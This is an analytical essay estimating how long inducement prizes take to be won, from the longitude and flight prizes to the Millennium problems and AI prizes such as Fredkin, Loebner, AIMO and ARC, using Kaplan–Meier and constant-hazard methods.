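3. The theorem that the code proves is the statement in Mathlib and not a variant. Two separate programs compared them.
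4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The communities took these tests from a blog post of November 12, eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the code had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By 19:06 an independent checker had accepted the whole proof, which relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the checkers are separate programs and other people ran them too.

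Checking a mathematical proof can take years. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal-sized balls, in 1998. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. Hales and his collaborators did not finish a formal check until 2014.

Formal checking settles whether the theorem is true, but Clay also wants mathematicians to understand why. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, it called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but held that their principles remained valid, and it defended the unhurried process. Its president, Martin Bridson,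 told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The Commissioners of Longitude took a similar position in 1765, when they agreed that Harrison's watch had passed its trial but still wanted to know how it worked. Clay has the better case, because its rules required general acceptance long before Alpöge had a proof, while Parliament changed Harrison's terms after he had passed. However, the 2018 rules require acceptance without mentioning understanding, and mathematicians could accept a theorem based on the Lean check alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but also that no human yet fully understood it.

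Clay's two-year wait was meant to expose mistakes and let a consensus form. A proof that has passed these checks largely no longer needs the wait to expose mistakes, but a consensus is still forming slowly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explaining the methods by November 22. In early December no journal had published a complete human-readable account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the two-year wait had not started.

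### Which date ends the wait?

The table gives the waiting time in years, counted from the day each prize was offered.

| Event | Fermat | Poincaré | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | June 1993: 85.0 | November 2002: 2.5 | September 8, 2026: 26.3 | November 20, 2026: 26.5 |
| Complete proof | September 1994: 86.2 | July 2003: 3.1 | September 5, 2026: 26.3, if correct | November 15, 2026: 26.5 |
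| Formal check | None before the award | None before the award | September 6, 2026: 26.3, by OpenAI | November 21, 2026: 26.5 |
| General acceptance | About 1995: 87 | About 2006: 6 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Award | June 1997: 89.0 | March 2010: 9.8 | 28.3 at the earliest | 28.5 at the earliest |

The achievement date is the date of the complete proof, though mathematicians can usually confirm it only later. For the Riemann hypothesis, that date is November 15, 2026, or a day later, and the formal check makes it unlikely to change. For Navier–Stokes, September 5 is a reasonable provisional date. Using the award date instead would make the most difference for Poincaré, where it would triple the wait.

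The greater difficulty is deciding which prizes to count as won. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the result as the second solution of a Millennium problem. In late November the Hindustan Times still counted only the Poincaré conjecture. A list based on Clay's awards has one success and six prizes still open after 26.5 years, while a list based on proofs has three successes and four open prizes.

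Dividing the number of successes by the total years the prizes stood unmet gives a rough estimate of the annual hazard. By early December 2026, the seven prizes had stood unmet for a combined total of about 162 years. Counting one success gives a hazard of about 0.6 percent a year and a half-life of about 110 years. Counting three gives about 1.9 percent and 37 years. Both estimates assume a constant hazard, but two solutions arrived within eleven weeks after 23 years without one, so neither estimate is a good guide to the four remaining problems.

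### Problems older than their prizes

All four problems existed long before anyone offered these prizes for them.

| Problem | Stated | Years from statement to proof | Years from prize to proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | About 1637 | About 357 | 86 |
| Poincaré | 1904 | 99 | 3 |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 92 | 26 |
| Riemann | 1859 | 167 | 26 |

Even the older dates involve some choice. For Navier–Stokes, 1934 is the year the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weaker sense but left open whether they stay smooth. For Riemann, a compiler could instead use 1900, when David Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of open problems. The French Academy of Sciences had also offered prizes for Fermat's theorem in 1816 and 1850, and in 1857 it gave its medal to Ernst Kummer, who had proved many cases but not the whole theorem.

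The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the aim was "not to define new challenges" but to record existing ones. Clay chose problems because they had gone unsolved for decades, so the time taken to win its prizes is weak evidence of how long a newly stated problem takes to solve. Counting from the prize offer can also make a hard problem look easy if the offer comes shortly before someone finishes a solution, as happened with the Poincaré conjecture. Counting from when a problem was first stated, as AI Impacts does in its study of conjectures, avoids this.

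## What happened to prizes for machine intelligence?

Sponsors have offered prizes for machine intelligence since 1980. The Fredkin Prize was for a computer that could beat the world chess champion, and IBM's Deep Blue won it in 1997. The Loebner Prize, from 1990, was for a computer that people could not tell from a human, and nobody won its main award in nearly 30 years. Two recent prizes, for mathematics and for abstract puzzles, have numerical targets but also limit how much computing an entrant may use and require the winner to share the system openly.

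### The Fredkin Prize for computer chess

Edward Fredkin, an American computer scientist, founded his prize at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and divided its goal into three steps. Chess suited this plan because federations already rated players by their tournament results against each other. A computer could enter the same tournaments and be rated the same way, so the judges had little to dispute.

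| Award | Condition | Winner | Achieved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Earn a master's rating | Belle | 1983 | 3 years |
| $10,000 | Earn a grandmaster's rating | Deep Thought | 1988 | 8 years |
| $100,000 | Beat the world champion | Deep Blue | May 1997 | 17 years |

Accounts of the two smaller awards differ. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, earned its official master's rating in 1983. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* is from that year, but Chess Programming Wiki dates the award to 1981. Time, which covered the $10,000 award when it was news, gave its condition as a grandmaster's rating. The wiki gives it as international master, a lower title.

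Deep Thought's results fit the higher standard better. According to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, the machine, built by Carnegie Mellon students, tied for second among more than 20 masters in May 1988. That August it tied for eighteenth at the U.S. Open despite hardware and software faults. Later that year it beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and shared first place in a California tournament. The students received their award in 1989.

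The final condition was ambiguous because "beat" could mean winning a game or a match. The Los Angeles Times article *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* describes the award as one for the first time a computer "beat a world chess champion". Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match four points to two. It won the rematch in May 1997, and three of its builders shared the money. Counting the single game would put the time to reach the target at 16 years instead of 17.

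All three machines chose moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, and faster search made them stronger. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million. The machines also benefited from chips that manufacturers were improving for other customers, much as the pilots who won the early flight prizes benefited from better engines. IBM spent far more on Deep Blue than the prize was worth.

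### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner offered a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program to pass a test of this kind. Middlebury's *The Turing Test Today* records that he agreed in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, in Massachusetts, to fund the contest. The Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first one in 1991.

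Judges there held conversations through several terminals. Programs controlled some of the terminals, and hidden people, called confederates, controlled the others. The judges scored how human each one seemed, and the programmer of the best program won $1,500 and a bronze medal. The museum announced that some later years would have open-ended tests, and that once a program passed one, the organisers would pay at least $100,000 and abolish the prize.

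The organisers of the first contest added two rules to give the programs a chance. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, describes them in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Each terminal was limited to a single topic, and judges had to chat naturally instead of setting traps. The winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Ignoring a question or answering it with a joke would normally give a program away, but a judge expecting whimsy could easily forgive it. Shieber says the referees had almost nothing to do. The judges kept to the rules, so nobody tested the programs hard.

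Shieber also argued that the contest came much too early. He contrasted it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, whose target was only modestly beyond existing engineering. Nobody in 1991 knew how to make a computer understand conversation, so an annual award for the best attempt mostly encouraged programmers to find better tricks. His argument applies more to the bronze medals than to the gold, which cost nothing while it went unclaimed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, objected more rudely, offering $100 in 1995 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because a gold medallist would end the contest and so earn the $100.

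The gold medal's condition also changed. By 2001 a winner needed speech and vision as well as text, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), and a $25,000 silver medal was offered for a program that fooled half the judges by text alone. PC Therapist had fooled half the judges in 1991, but under the restricted rules. In 2008 the best program, Elbot, fooled three of twelve judges in five-minute conversations. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize*, an announcement of the 2011 contest, described the gold medal's condition only as responses indistinguishable from a human's, without mentioning speech or vision.

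A British AI society, AISB, took over the contest in 2014, and Loebner died in 2016. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the annual award for the fourth year running. That contest seems to have been the last. No one had won the silver or gold medal, so the entry for the gold is "more than 29 years".

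A program met the text-only goal after the contest had stopped. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a test in which judges exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to act out a particular personality, as the human 73 percent of the time. That result, about 35 years after Loebner's first offer, would have met the silver medal's condition as the Herald Tribune reported it.

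Conversation was a much harder problem than chess for the computers of the 1990s, so the vague condition explains only part of the difference between the two prizes. But the vagueness does make it hard to say how long the Loebner Prize's target took to reach. The answer could be one year under the rules of 1991, about 35 years for a short text conversation, or still unknown if the program must also look and sound like a person.

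### The AIMO Prize

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, and 67 of the 630 contestants earned one, according to The Express Tribune.

In November 2023 XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. It reserved $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to reach the gold-medal standard in a contest approved by the organisers, and the rest for progress prizes. The early progress rounds ran on the competition website Kaggle, and every problem had a whole-number answer so that a computer could mark it. A team called Numina won the first round in 2024 with 29 correct answers out of 50, and a team from the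 chip maker Nvidia won the second in 2025 with 34.

These scores don't show how close the teams were to a gold medal, because a correct number can come from a flawed argument and Olympiad judges mark the argument. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a new round in which experts would grade proofs for six Olympiad-style problems. Entrants could use only OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, three families of fully open models whose developers publish their training data and code. Most companies that call a model open release only its weights, the numbers that training produces. As of mid-2026, the $5 million grand prize appears to be unpaid.

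By then laboratory models had long since reached the standard. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Willison notes that both models worked without tools or internet access. Google's model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. The year before, Google's systems had solved four, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

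The evidence is stronger for Google's result than for OpenAI's. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that the IMO officially graded Google's answers, while OpenAI's came from an experimental model that used extended computing. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the company had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours per problem. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing either model had used or whether people had helped. Both companies kept their models closed, so neither result could win the AIMO grand prize.

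An openly shared model may have reached gold level too. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which the company says also solved five of the six 2025 problems. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) makes a similar claim for a newer DeepSeek model at a tiny cost, but Cline sells AI coding software and no independent judge has confirmed it. Even if both claims are right, a company's own test on published problems does not count as entering an approved contest.

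### The ARC Prize

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are fairly easy for people. Two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

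Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize in June 2024. The grand prize was for the first team to solve 85 percent of a hidden set of puzzles on Kaggle's computers and publish its code. The best score that year was 55.5 percent, from a team that declined to publish, so the award for the top score went to a team with 53.5 percent. In December 2024, a few weeks after the contest closed, ARC Prize tested o3, an unreleased OpenAI model. It scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing.

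The organisers replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and offered $700,000 for a score of 85 percent in a contest that opened on March 26, 2025. Over the next seven months, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. ARC Prize lists the winning team, NVARC, with a score of 24 percent at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, and the grand prize went unclaimed.

Reaching 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people than the organisers' figures might suggest. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that every puzzle was solved by at least two human testers. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that treating this as a human score of 100 percent combines different people's successes, and that some puzzles counted as solved when testers had solved only part of them. It reports no known case of a person scoring 100 percent on the set used to test commercial models. The average person in ARC Prize's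 own study scored about 60 percent.

#### How the 2026 round changed the terms

The 2026 round ran from March 25 to November 2, with results scheduled for December 4. The ARC-AGI-2 terms published before the round opened made it more like a best-entry contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that this would be the puzzles' last year, so the organisers would give the grand prize to the top score, whatever it was. First place was worth $425,000. Another $200,000 was reserved for the first entry to reach 85 percent, and the organisers intended to carry it over to 2027 if nobody did.

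A newspaper could report that somebody had won the ARC grand prize even though no entry had come near its original target. A compiler who copied the date of that win would record a feat that might not have happened. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a score of 31.53 percent on the 2026 leaderboard, which the team got by combining its own program with the 2025 winner's.

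The 2026 round also introduced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal for themselves, and their score depends on both whether they finish and how many actions they take. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100 percent, and the money carries over each year until an entry achieves it. The organisers awarded the first $37,500 in progress prizes to the best openly shared entries submitted by June 30, 2026. All three winners used open models small enough to run on the contest's own machines (ARC Prize, 2026).

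### How a capability can exist while its prize stays unclaimed

Laboratory models scored far higher than the contestants on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In February 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, compared with the 24 percent that had won the contest three months earlier. Later models passed 85 percent, but none of these scores were eligible for the grand prize.

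Cost is one reason. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a contest budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Deep Think cost more than $13 a puzzle, over 30 times the limit. Google could not have entered it anyway, because contest entries run without internet access, which rules out models available only through a company's own servers.

The requirement to publish is probably the greater obstacle. ARC Prize requires entrants to put their code and methods in the public domain before they receive their official scores, and any outside model they use must also be open. A company that earns billions selling access to its best model has no reason to give it away for $700,000. The Archon prize for genome sequencing had a similar problem, since its $10 million was small compared with the sales of the firms best able to win it.

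The sponsors set these conditions because they want other researchers to be able to use the winning method, and because Chollet has long argued that a program which needs enormous amounts of computing to solve a puzzle shows less intelligence than one which needs little. Their target is a certain score from an open system that uses little computing, and no system has met it yet. Anyone who wants to know when AI could first do the task needs a different date from the one when the prize is won.

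| Prize | Posed | Wait under the prize's rules | Wait for the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO grand prize | November 2023 | About 3 years so far | 1.6 years, to July 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 85 percent | June 2024 | More than 0.4 years, when the contest closed | 0.5 years, to December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 85 percent | March 2025 | More than 0.6 years, when the 2025 contest closed | About a year, to 2026 |
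| ARC-AGI-3, 100 percent | March 2026 | Open until won | 99.9 percent after 0.4 years |

The entries in the last column are less certain than they look. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of puzzles, which the companies' servers receive, and keeps a separate private set for the contest's final scores. A model's scores on the two sets may differ. A company can also claim Olympiad gold more easily when it chooses whether to announce its result.

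### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In the spring of 2026 the best models scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On September 3 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Because the adapter let Astra reuse earlier work, its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points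 out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued that the Standard harness held models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning from earlier moves. The complaint is fair, since a person playing the game remembers the thinking behind the last move. But scores from different harnesses can't be compared. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

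TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent on the Standard harness, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. A prize for this task therefore has to specify the harness as well as the score, or two judges could test the same model and disagree about whether it had won. ARC Prize's contest avoids the problem by requiring entrants to submit their whole system. Astra could not have entered because it is a closed model that runs on its maker's servers, and its score of 99.9 percent would have fallen just short of the 100 percent that the grand prize requires.

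At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. He called the results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability.

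## What waiting time do the prizes show when they are counted together?

Twelve well-documented prizes offered since 1714, eight of them won and four unclaimed, have a combined half-life of roughly 25 years. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 13 years or 50. The estimate depends heavily on whether the list includes a few more short aviation prizes or one very long mathematical one, but hardly at all on whether the longitude prize is counted as ending in 1764 or 1773.

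### Existing lists of prizes

The best-known attempt at a general list is AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), which took about 10 to 12 hours of research. It includes only prizes whose goal was well specified and reachable mainly through intellectual or technological progress, and whose sponsor announced a specific sum before anyone achieved the goal. AI Impacts warns that it did not look into every prize that seemed to qualify and could not answer every question about the ones it included.

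The published summary has eight rows, and seven of them overlap with prizes whose dates are easy to check.

| Row in the summary | Years listed | Wait those years imply | Wait from offer to achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 1714–1735 | 21 years | 50 years |
| Orteig | 1919–1927 | 8 years | 8 years |
| Kremer | 1959–1977 | 18 years | About 18 years |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2004–2005 | 1 year | About 3 years |
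| Millennium problems | 2000–2010 | 10 years | 3.1 years, for Poincaré |
| XPrize (six prizes) | 1996–2025 | None for any one prize | 8.4 years, for Ansari |
| *Daily Mail* (several prizes) | 1906–1930 | None for any one prize | 0.8 to 6.2 years, for three of them |

Only the Orteig and Kremer rows give the time from the offer to the winning feat. The longitude row ends in 1735, when Harrison finished his first sea clock, which had not yet been to sea. The Barbados trial was still 29 years away. The DARPA row starts with the first contest instead of the announcement in 2002. The Millennium row ends when Clay offered Perelman the money, almost seven years after he finished his proof. The eighth row is NASA's Green Flight Challenge for fuel-efficient aircraft (2009 to 2011). It was a scheduled competition, so its two years reflect the timetable more than the task.

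The summary also has no label for a failed prize, only "awarded", "ongoing" and "other". It lists five X Prizes as ongoing and one as awarded, although by 2022 the Google Lunar and Archon prizes had both ended without a winner. An average waiting time taken from these rows would cover only the prizes that were won. AI Impacts keeps the full dataset and its sources in a separate spreadsheet, and the summary is reasonable for a day and a half of work, but its dates can't be used as waiting times without checking each one.

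A survey of innovation prizes by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American advocacy group that works on patents and medicines, is better in one way, because it lists prizes by the year the sponsor first offered them, which is when the count should start. But it also includes prizes that politicians proposed and nobody set up, and it covers some fields more fully than others.

### Twelve prizes in order of waiting time

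The twelve prizes below cover navigation, flight, spaceflight, mathematics, computing and nanotechnology, and are a worked example, not a random sample. For the four unclaimed prizes, the first column gives the time until the offer ended or, for the Feynman Grand Prize, the time so far.

| Years | Prize | What happened | Prizes under observation just before | Share still unmet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
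| 1.0 | Hearst | Expired | 12 | 100% |
| 1.6 | Kremer, Channel | Won | 11 | 91% |
| 8.0 | Orteig | Won | 10 | 82% |
| 8.4 | Ansari | Won | 9 | 73% |
| 10.5 | Google Lunar | Expired | 8 | 73% |
| 17 | Fredkin, last step | Won | 7 | 62% |
| 18 | Kremer, figure of eight | Won | 6 | 52% |
| 29 | Loebner, gold medal | Contest stopped | 5 | 52% |
| 30 | Feynman Grand Prize | Still open | 4 | 52% |
| 33 | Sikorsky | Won | 3 | 35% |
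| 50 | Longitude | Won | 2 | 17% |
| 86.2 | Wolfskehl | Won | 1 | 0% |

The median wait for the eight prizes that were won was 17.5 years, halfway between the waits for the last Fredkin award and the first Kremer prize. The average was 27.8 years, but without the Wolfskehl Prize it would be more than eight years lower. Neither figure includes the four unclaimed prizes, two of which had already gone about 30 years without a winner.

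### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

In 1958 two American statisticians, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, published a way to use finished and unfinished cases together. It estimates S(t), the share of targets still unmet after t years:

S(t) = the product, over every win up to time t, of (1 − prizes won at that time ÷ prizes still unmet and under observation just before it)

The last two columns of the table show the calculation. Hearst's prize expired after one year, so 11 prizes were left when somebody won the Kremer Channel prize at 1.6 years. That win left 10/11, or 91 percent, unmet. Orteig's prize was one of ten still unmet at eight years, so its win reduced the 91 percent by a tenth, to 82 percent.

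An unclaimed prize never lowers the curve, but it makes each later win lower it by more. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, at 17 years, the Google Lunar prize had dropped out and seven prizes were left, so the win removed a seventh of the remaining share. After 30 years only three prizes were left. The Sikorsky prize then removed a third of what remained, and the longitude prize removed half. The curve beyond 30 years therefore depends on three prizes, all of which were won.

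The Kaplan–Meier median, the time at which the curve first falls to 50 percent or below, is 33 years, nearly twice the median of the winners. This figure is less exact than it looks, because the curve stayed at 52 percent from year 18 until year 33. One more early win would have brought the median down to 18 years. The usual approximate 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 50 years.

The Loebner Prize fits the method's assumptions worst of the prizes that drop out. Its organisers stopped holding the contest before anyone had come near the gold medal, and a prize like that probably had a longer wait ahead than the others on the list.

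### The constant-hazard estimate

A simpler method assumes one constant hazard for every target on the list. As with Clay's seven problems, it divides the number of wins by the total years the prizes stood unmet:

hazard = prizes won ÷ total years unmet = 8 ÷ 292.7 = 0.027, or about 2.7 percent a year

The 292.7 years include 70.5 years from the four unclaimed prizes. At a constant hazard h, the share of targets still unmet after t years is e^(−ht). This share falls to one half at t = ln 2 ÷ h, which gives a half-life of 25.4 years.

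The estimate rests on only eight wins, so another set of similar prizes could easily have given a different answer. A rough 95 percent interval comes from multiplying and dividing the estimate by e^(1.96/√d), where d is the number of wins. With eight wins this factor is almost exactly 2, so the interval for the half-life is about 13 to 51 years. This range accounts for chance but not for the possibility that these twelve are the wrong prizes to count.

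### Which choices change the answer

The table below repeats the three calculations with one thing changed at a time.

| What changes | Median of won prizes | Kaplan–Meier median | Half-life at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (longitude ends in 1764) | 17.5 | 33 | 25.4 |
| Longitude ends in 1735 | 17.5 | 21 | 22.8 |
| Longitude ends in 1773 | 17.5 | 33 | 26.1 |
| Award dates replace achievement dates | 17.5 | 33 | 26.4 |
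| Wolfskehl Prize left out | 17 | 18 | 20.4 |
| Ended offers followed to the present or to the feat | 17 | 18 | 24.4 |
| Six shorter prizes added | 8 | 17 | 16.8 |

Counting to the award date instead of the date the target was reached changes the total little. It adds nine years for the longitude prize, almost three for Wolfskehl's, and at most a few months for the others, which is about 12 years in a total of 293. The choice can be crucial for a single prize, as with the Poincaré conjecture, but it matters much less for a group of prizes with long waits.

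The argument over when Harrison won has a slightly larger effect. Dating his win to 1735 lowers the half-life by two and a half years and the Kaplan–Meier median by twelve. The median moves more because a win at 21 years comes before the Loebner and Feynman prizes leave the count. The win therefore removes a fifth of the remaining share, which takes the curve below 50 percent. Nobody has a good case for 1735, and the dates that historians might defend, from 1762 to 1775, all leave the median at 33 years and the half-life between 25 and 26.5.

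Leaving out the Wolfskehl Prize matters more, because its 86 years are 29 percent of all the years in the calculation. Together, it and the longitude prize account for nearly half. Without the Wolfskehl Prize, the half-life falls to 20 years and the Kaplan–Meier median falls by 15 years, to 18. A compiler could reasonably exclude it on the grounds that proving a theorem is different from building a flying machine.

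Another option is to keep tracking each target after its prize offer ends. Maynard's 1919 flight then counts as a win for Hearst's target at nine years. By the end of 2026, the lunar target had gone unmet for 19 years and Loebner's full condition, with speech and vision, for 36. The half-life hardly changes, because the extra win shortens it about as much as the extra years lengthen it. The Kaplan–Meier curve, however, reaches exactly 50 percent at 18 years, which shows how easily the 33-year figure could change.

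The largest change comes from adding prizes. The original twelve omit the Deutsch prize, three *Daily Mail* prizes (the Channel, London to Manchester, and the Atlantic), the DARPA Grand Challenge and the Archon prize. Five of those six had winners within about six years, and Archon ended unclaimed after 6.8 years. Adding all six lowers the half-life from 25 years to 17 and the median for the won prizes from 17.5 years to 8. Adding Clay's seven problems to the original twelve instead raises the half-life to 29 years if Navier–Stokes and Riemann count as solved, and to 35 if only Poincaré does. So defensible lists of real target prizes with checked dates give half-lives from 17 to 35 years.

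Counting the unclaimed prizes is the other choice that matters. It moves the typical wait from 17.5 years to somewhere between 25 and 33.

### Why one hazard describes no particular prize

As a group, the twelve prizes fit a constant hazard surprisingly well, meaning that the yearly chance of a win does not seem to change much as a prize ages. In the first ten years after the offers, there were three wins in 99 combined years of waiting, or 3.0 percent a year. The rate was 3.1 percent between years 10 and 20, and 2.3 percent after year 20.

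That steadiness partly depends on which prizes are on the list. Adding the six shorter prizes raises the rate in the first ten years to 6.6 percent and leaves the later rates at 3.1 and 2.3 percent. The rate then falls as a prize ages, as expected when a list mixes easy and hard targets.

Splitting the original twelve prizes by subject shows the mixture more directly. The seven prizes for flight and spaceflight had five wins in 80.5 years, a half-life of 11 years. The other five had three wins in 212 years, a half-life of 49 years. The combined half-life of 25 years describes neither group. The split could be partly luck, because with so few wins the intervals for the two half-lives (5 to 27 years and 16 to about 150 years) overlap. The choice of rate still makes a large practical difference. For a new prize, the chance of a win within ten years is 46 percent at the flight rate, 13 percent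 at the rate for the other five, and 24 percent at the combined rate.

The hazard also changes over the life of a single prize. For Orteig's prize, it was close to zero in the first five years, when nobody made an attempt, and very high by the spring of 1927. Assuming a constant hazard means that the prize had the same chance of being won each year while it remained open, and that the win came late by chance.

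For these reasons, the constant hazard is best read as a summary of how quickly, on average, the prizes on a particular list were won. It is a weak guide to any one prize, and it becomes weaker the more one knows about the task.

### How mathematical conjectures compare

Conjectures are the large set of precise targets most similar to the prizes, and two groups have estimated waiting times for them. Bergal took conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled, and updated the list in 2020. A Kaplan–Meier curve through these dates closely fits a constant hazard of about 0.6 percent a year, or a half-life of 117 years. This hazard is less than a quarter of the rate for the twelve prizes.

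Part of the gap comes from the difference in subject, since the one mathematics prize among the twelve took 86 years. Another part may come from which conjectures people remember. Bergal lists several biases that have opposite effects. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and recently solved conjectures are also easier to remember. Both biases would overcount solved conjectures and make the half-life too short. But hard conjectures may become famous because they were hard, which would make the half-life too long. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

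The fit is also rough. Bergal used a spreadsheet function that draws a straight line through the logarithms of the points on the curve. The last point, at 750 years, is zero, which has no logarithm, so Bergal had to leave it out. The function gives every point equal weight, although those at the far end of the curve rest on very few conjectures. According to the write-up, the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points.

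Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia but found a shorter wait. They listed about 160 conjectures and excluded 16 whose exact years they could not find, which left 60 solved and 84 open. The simplest model they could not reject was a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, although they drew on much the same source.

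Hisano and Sornette were responding to a 2010 article in *New Scientist* that had used 18 solved problems, and no open ones, to forecast future proofs. A reader had complained that this biased the result, the same mistake as averaging only the prizes that somebody won. Hisano and Sornette pointed out a second problem, which affects any historical list. The number of new conjectures in their data grew by about 2 percent a year, which triples it every 55 years, so most conjectures on the list are too young to have shown a long wait. At that growth rate, waits of 100 years among solved conjectures are only about a seventh as common, relative to very short waits, as they would be if the number of new conjectures each year had stayed constant.

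Prizes have the same weakness. Sponsors offered seven of the twelve after 1975, so none of those seven could have had a wait of more than 49 years by 2026. The only two waits longer than 33 years were for prizes offered in 1714 and 1908. Including the open prizes corrects for this as far as the data allow, but no method can recover waits too long to have been observed yet.

The paper also found too few conjectures with waits between a few years and a few decades, probably because people forget problems that were solved without much struggle. To reduce the effect of this gap, it dropped every conjecture with a wait under 20 years. It then fitted four types of distribution to the remaining waits and could not tell which fitted best. It concluded that the history of mathematics has changed too much, and left too little data, for a firm answer.

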